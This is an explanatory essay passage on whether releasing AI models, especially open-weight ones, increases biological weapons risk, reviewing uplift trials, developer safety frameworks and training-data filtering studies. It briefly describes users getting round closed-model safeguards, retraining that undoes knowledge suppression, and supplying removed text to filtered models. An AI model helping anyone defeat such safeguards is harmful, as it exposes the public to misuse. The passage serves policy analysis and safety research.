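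Some developers have put versions of this reasoning into their safety policies. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, reserves its highest risk level for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. On a literal reading, a model no longer meets that standard once another model can enable the same scenario. But Meta's framework also holds back models that give significant uplift towards such a scenario, so a model that fails the "uniquely" test can still be withheld.

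### How a model differs from the H5N1 papers

The flu papers were fixed texts, so a reviewer in 2012 could read everything that a journal was about to publish. A reader who did not understand a step had to find someone to explain it, whereas a model can answer follow-up questions and adapt the explanation to what the person already knows. People can also change a model after its release, and the changed version may do things that its developer tested for and ruled out.

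Redaction may also be harder for a model than for a paper. With the flu papers, editors knew which details they were removing. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology text out of the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved several other biology datasets. The model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model whose biology data the company had not halved.

AI developers, however, can offer the kind of controlled access that US officials failed to arrange for the H5N1 papers. A company can host a model on its own computers, let millions of people use it, watch for misuse and correct faults for everyone at once. Hosting is imperfect, since users get round the safeguards of closed models, and Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed release is safe. But it gives developers an option between publishing a model in full and withholding it. Controlled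 access to the weights is much less reliable. Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to researchers, and the weights soon leaked.

Developers cannot recall released weights, just as a journal cannot recall a published paper. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that even a leading open-weight model of 2024 fits on a USB stick.

### The argument in 2025–26

In July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others signed an open letter defending open-weight models, as Constantin reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (2026). OpenAI signed soon afterwards, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*. By August, more than a hundred other companies had also signed, but Anthropic had not.

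The signatories warned against premature restrictions. They also argued, as 杨 reported in *黄仁勋首推、马斯克转发* for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, that closed models are not inherently safe, because intruders can breach them and they can fail in ways that outsiders cannot see. *通篇不提中国AI的公开信* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese site 虎嗅网, objected to the letter's comparison with open-source software. Programmers can read source code line by line, but nobody can read billions of parameters that way, so outsiders can test an open model without understanding it as they would a program. Outside researchers can still examine an open-weight model more deeply than a hosted one, although the developer cannot make everyone who downloaded it install a correction.

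Other benefits are easier to establish. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patients' data to another company. Researchers can repeat an experiment on the same model years later, and speakers of minority languages can adapt a model they could not afford to train. Security teams can use open-weight models to find and repair flaws. The effect on competition is less certain. The *International AI Safety Report* expects more competition among companies that build applications, but not necessarily among those that train the models.

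Open-weight models are also close behind the leaders. Astral Codex Ten puts the gap at about six months and says it has held for several years. 吕 (2026) reported in *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？* that the average performance gap had narrowed to 3.3%. If the six-month estimate is right, a dangerous ability that first appears in a hosted model will be available to download about half a year later, unless developers hold it back. Controlled access would then mostly gain time, as Yuen hoped redaction would in 2012.

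Few people openly campaign for a complete ban on open-weight models. According to Astral Codex Ten, some members of the Trump administration lean against open weights because the best ones come from China, but they have not explicitly asked for a ban. Anthropic has said that it supports "open-weights models that don't have dangerous capabilities." This doesn't settle what to do about models that do have them, and the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

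The blog itself favors waiting, arguing that the closed models' lead will give some warning, that early misuse will probably be limited, and that governments will act quickly after the first serious incident. It concedes that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there may be no small attack before a very large one. Another problem with waiting is that a ban passed after an attack would stop new releases but leave people with every model they had already downloaded.

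## Does easy, gathered access add anything to scattered public information?

Anyone with an internet connection can read much of what biologists have published. Turning those papers into finished laboratory work takes a lot more effort, and an AI model might help with several parts of it.

| Kind of help | Ordinary search engine | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Finding sources | Yes, if the user knows what to search for | Yes, even from a vague description, though it may invent some |
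| Choosing among them | Ranks pages, but the user must judge whether a method fits | Recommends a method, sometimes the wrong one |
| Combining them | No | Yes |
| Explaining them at the reader's level | Only if someone has already written a suitable explanation | Yes, and it answers follow-up questions |
| Working out what went wrong | Only if someone has described the same problem online | Yes, from the user's own description or photograph |

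Help with finding and choosing sources mainly raises q (getting the information) in the earlier formula, while explanation and troubleshooting can also raise a (being able to act on it). Search engines already do much of the finding, so the argument that models add something depends mostly on the other rows.

The distinction between scattered and gathered information is getting blurry, because search engines now show AI-written summaries above their results. Researchers running trials in 2025 had to keep these summaries from participants in the internet-only group.

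### Trials of written work

In early 2024, two trials found little or no benefit. The research institute RAND (2024) had small teams play attackers planning a biological attack, some with a language model and the internet and others with only the internet. Each member could spend up to 80 hours over seven weeks. The plans made with models were not significantly more viable, and RAND concluded that the models' worrying answers "generally mirror information readily available on the internet." But the trial was small, and the participants used public versions of the models, which refused some requests. RAND wanted to test more models with more people to make the method more sensitive.

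OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial in which 50 biologists and 50 students answered questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, with or without GPT-4. GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy score by 0.88 points out of 10 and the students' by 0.25. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift" and said it was too small to be conclusive. A forum post reporting these figures was titled *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs on viability*, which claims more than the trial showed.

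People drew similar conclusions from the content of the models' answers. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) quotes a US government commission on biotechnology, which said in January 2024 that models did not significantly increase the risk because they provided no information beyond what was on the internet. That premise may well have been true, but it covers only the first row of the table. A model could still help someone use public information, just as a tutor can help a student pass an exam without saying anything new.

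In small trials that Anthropic ran in 2025 before releasing Claude Opus 4, novices who had the model did notably better at planning how to acquire a biological weapon, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). This contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 under stricter protections. The company said it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people who have basic scientific training. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier uplift studies had as few as eight to ten participants, so their estimates could easily be far off.

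Zhang and colleagues then ran a broader trial. Ten people without a scientific background answered written biology questions, sometimes with several mid-2025 models and sometimes with only the internet. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds but little biology, did longer tasks on a computer. Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Even the low end of that interval is a large effect, and everyone in the comparison group could search the web.

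The one exception among the eight sets of tasks was a long virology exercise in which the researchers gave every participant the key published paper. People with models scored 53% and people without them 58%, which is no real difference. Zhang and colleagues suspect that providing the paper removed much of the models' advantage because participants no longer had to search for it. If so, a good part of what models add is help with finding and choosing the right source. The evidence is shaky, though, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

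Participants most often rated explaining concepts (35%) and finding information (25%) as the most useful help, and only 12% chose error detection. But the clearest change in the answers was that major errors were corrected more often, by 37 percentage points. The confidence interval runs from 6 to 67 points, so the size of this change is very uncertain.

The Virology Capabilities Test, released in 2025, also tests troubleshooting, with difficult questions about practical laboratory problems. OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Specialists averaged only 21.1% on the part without images, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, novices scored 5% on the test with the internet and 28% with models. The Beam report cautions that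 the test measures knowledge "rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability," and the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material.

### A trial in a real laboratory

Answering a question about an experiment is easier than doing the experiment. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported the largest test of whether models help people do experiments. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience access to a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off. The other 76 had only the internet.

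Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They did not work with a dangerous virus. Staff set goals but gave no instructions, and participants had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure, which the team chose in advance, was whether a participant completed all three core tasks.

Four people with models managed it (5.2%), as did five with only the internet (6.6%).

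This difference is far from statistically significant, but the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but so few people succeeded in either group that the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with models cutting novices' chance of success by about three quarters or making it about 2.6 times as large.

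Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised novices' success rate from 6.6% to about 12% with models. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 17%. So the trial is decent evidence against a fivefold effect but only weak evidence against a twofold one.

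Other measures suggest a modest benefit. In cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), 69% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance overall but was significant among people who attended nearly every session. Of the 22 steps the team tracked across the tasks, 21 were reached by more people with models than without. Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that models make success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). This estimate deserves less weight than the main result because the team pooled the results after learning how few people had succeeded.

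Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the weeks, people with access to models came to see them as less helpful, while people without access grew more convinced that models would have helped them.

The trial also left out some real obstacles, such as acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory. It lasted only eight weeks, and participants could study only during sessions. Some of these limits made the tasks easier than a real project and others made them harder, so the success rates are weak evidence of how many novices could complete a real project.

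A smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), had the same aim. It defined "real uplift" as raising an untrained person's skills until they can competently perform a complex technical task. It found no significant difference between participants who had a model and those who had only the internet, but with ten participants, it could hardly have found one unless the effect was enormous.

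### Wrong advice and newer models

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, offered a different explanation for the laboratory result, which many people had taken as proof that novices lack the necessary hand skills. With colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, they read the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models, focusing on a task that begins with choosing the right pieces of DNA. Making that choice takes reading and reasoning but no hand skill.

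The original analysis counted 56 people in the group with models as having requested the right pieces, and 12 of them succeeded, a rate of 21% at the hands-on stage. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones, or had used the wrong method. Only 29 had a combination that could have worked, and the success rate among them was up to 41%. The models had frequently given wrong advice.

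The 29 may have been unusually capable people, so the others would not necessarily have done as well with better advice, but the reanalysis makes it harder to attribute the whole result to poor manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and handle poorly written questions better. They expect a new trial could show more uplift. Nobody appears to have repeated the full laboratory trial with such models, so the best evidence on bench work is more than a year old.

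Newer models still make serious mistakes in planning experiments. In *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a test of the same general kind of laboratory work, the best system, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, produced an acceptable protocol 27% of the time. On 14 of the 50 tasks, it failed in all ten attempts. It rarely lacked basic knowledge, but more often skipped checks that experienced biologists make routinely. A novice would be unlikely to notice the omissions.

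AI companies have to decide how to treat new models without waiting for another eight-week trial. In a September 2026 system card, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached its threshold for help with known types of chemical and biological weapons. In November it judged that the more capable Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, for novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with this but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

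These judgments are precautions, like OpenAI's "High" label. But the lower threshold is hard to reconcile with the "already out there" argument. Much of the knowledge behind known weapons is public in some form, so the threshold makes sense only if a model can make public knowledge more dangerous.

It is harder to say how much uplift would matter. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a hypothetical finding of fivefold uplift in a repeat of the laboratory trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. That is a large increase for a disaster of this kind, but the figure is an informed guess about an event with very few precedents.

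### Was written information ever the obstacle?

An older objection is based on tacit knowledge. The term goes back to Michael Polanyi, who argued that science depends on know-how passed on through practice as well as on explicit methods. If a novice fails for lack of this know-how, more text will not help much, whether it comes from a journal or a chatbot. 1a3orn's argument that laboratory work makes up nearly all of the difficulty was a version of this objection.

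In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), Brent and McKelvey reply that people have overrated this barrier. They divide practical skill into smaller abilities and argue that a model can describe many of them in words. Their main example is the Norwegian terrorist who built a bomb in 2011. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), which summarises their argument, says that he had no real scientific training, learned from online sources and solved unexpected problems. Brent and McKelvey also questioned three AI models from 2024 about recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA and judged the guidance accurate.

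The Norwegian case shows that a determined amateur can acquire difficult technical skills from text. It doesn't show how many others tried and failed, and it involved chemistry rather than virology. He did it without AI, so the case is better evidence that scattered public information can be dangerous than that models add anything to it. In the conversations with the models, two experts judged the instructions to be correct, but no novice tried to follow them. The laboratory trial later showed how much can go wrong between having correct instructions and carrying them out.

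In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and their SecureBio colleagues estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, while learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. They think the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills. The trial by Hong and colleagues partly supports them. Hong's team expected cell culture to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the novices managed it with only the internet. But after eight weeks in a well-stocked laboratory, about 94% of all participants had not completed the core tasks, so the barrier is real even if people have described it badly.

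The other barriers may fall. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), a set of test questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge, notes that automation and outsourcing may make equipment and materials less of an obstacle, and that some knowledge helps people get past those obstacles.

The tacit-knowledge objection is also a better defence of publishing papers than of releasing an AI model that teaches well. If people are held back by a lack of practical skill, another paper does little harm, but a tool that teaches the skill could do a lot, even if every sentence it produces is already online. Anyone who applies the objection to an AI model therefore has to show that the model teaches badly. The laboratory trial gives some support for that for mid-2025 models and beginners. It doesn't cover people who already have basic skills and need help with the skills that take years to learn, where the troubleshooting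 scores are most worrying.

### Removing public text from a model

If gathering public information adds nothing, leaving some of it out of a model's training data should make no difference. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several small open-weight models from scratch. For some of the models, they first filtered out documents that appeared to concern dual-use biology, which made up about 8% of the main training text. The filters were deliberately broad, so they also removed a good deal of harmless text. The filtering changed only the training data, and the removed documents stayed on the web.

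The filtered models had much less knowledge of the targeted subjects. On WMDP questions that did not show the possible answers side by side, they scored about at chance. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss in the models' general abilities.

The loss was also durable. Earlier methods trained a finished model to suppress knowledge it had learned, and retraining could undo this within a few hundred steps. The filtered models still resisted recovering the knowledge when O'Brien and colleagues retrained them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant scientific text. Retraining on unrelated text did not restore it either, although it quickly undid one of the earlier methods.

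But the filtered models could use the knowledge when someone supplied it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers, and a filtered model answered them well when given the relevant summary. Adding one of the earlier suppression methods made the model worse at using the text, but no defence withstood retraining combined with supplied text.

O'Brien and colleagues observe in a footnote that people who can give a model a search tool could use the tool themselves, so the model probably adds little in such cases. This "already out there" argument holds for looking up a single fact, but it is less convincing when someone does not know what to search for or cannot understand what they find. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, novices with search engines got about 5% of the answers right.

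Withholding text from a model can have an effect even while the text remains on the web. Users then have to find the material themselves and recognise what matters, which is a real obstacle if it is scattered across specialist journals but almost none if it is one search away. Gathering it is also expensive. O'Brien and colleagues say the WMDP questions and the accompanying collection of documents cost over $200,000 to make, and they think collecting good text might be harder for an attacker than paying for the computing.

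The developer of a hosted model can also train it without the hazardous text and then connect it to a database of that text for trusted users only. But anyone who has the documents can give them to an open-weight model.

These results come from models much smaller than the leading ones, and from questions about facts. A more capable model may work out some of what its developer removed. OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss seemed to weaken the model only slightly in biology, which suggests that the method may not transfer easily to larger models. But OpenAI filtered its data differently, so comparing the two results doesn't isolate the effect of model size.
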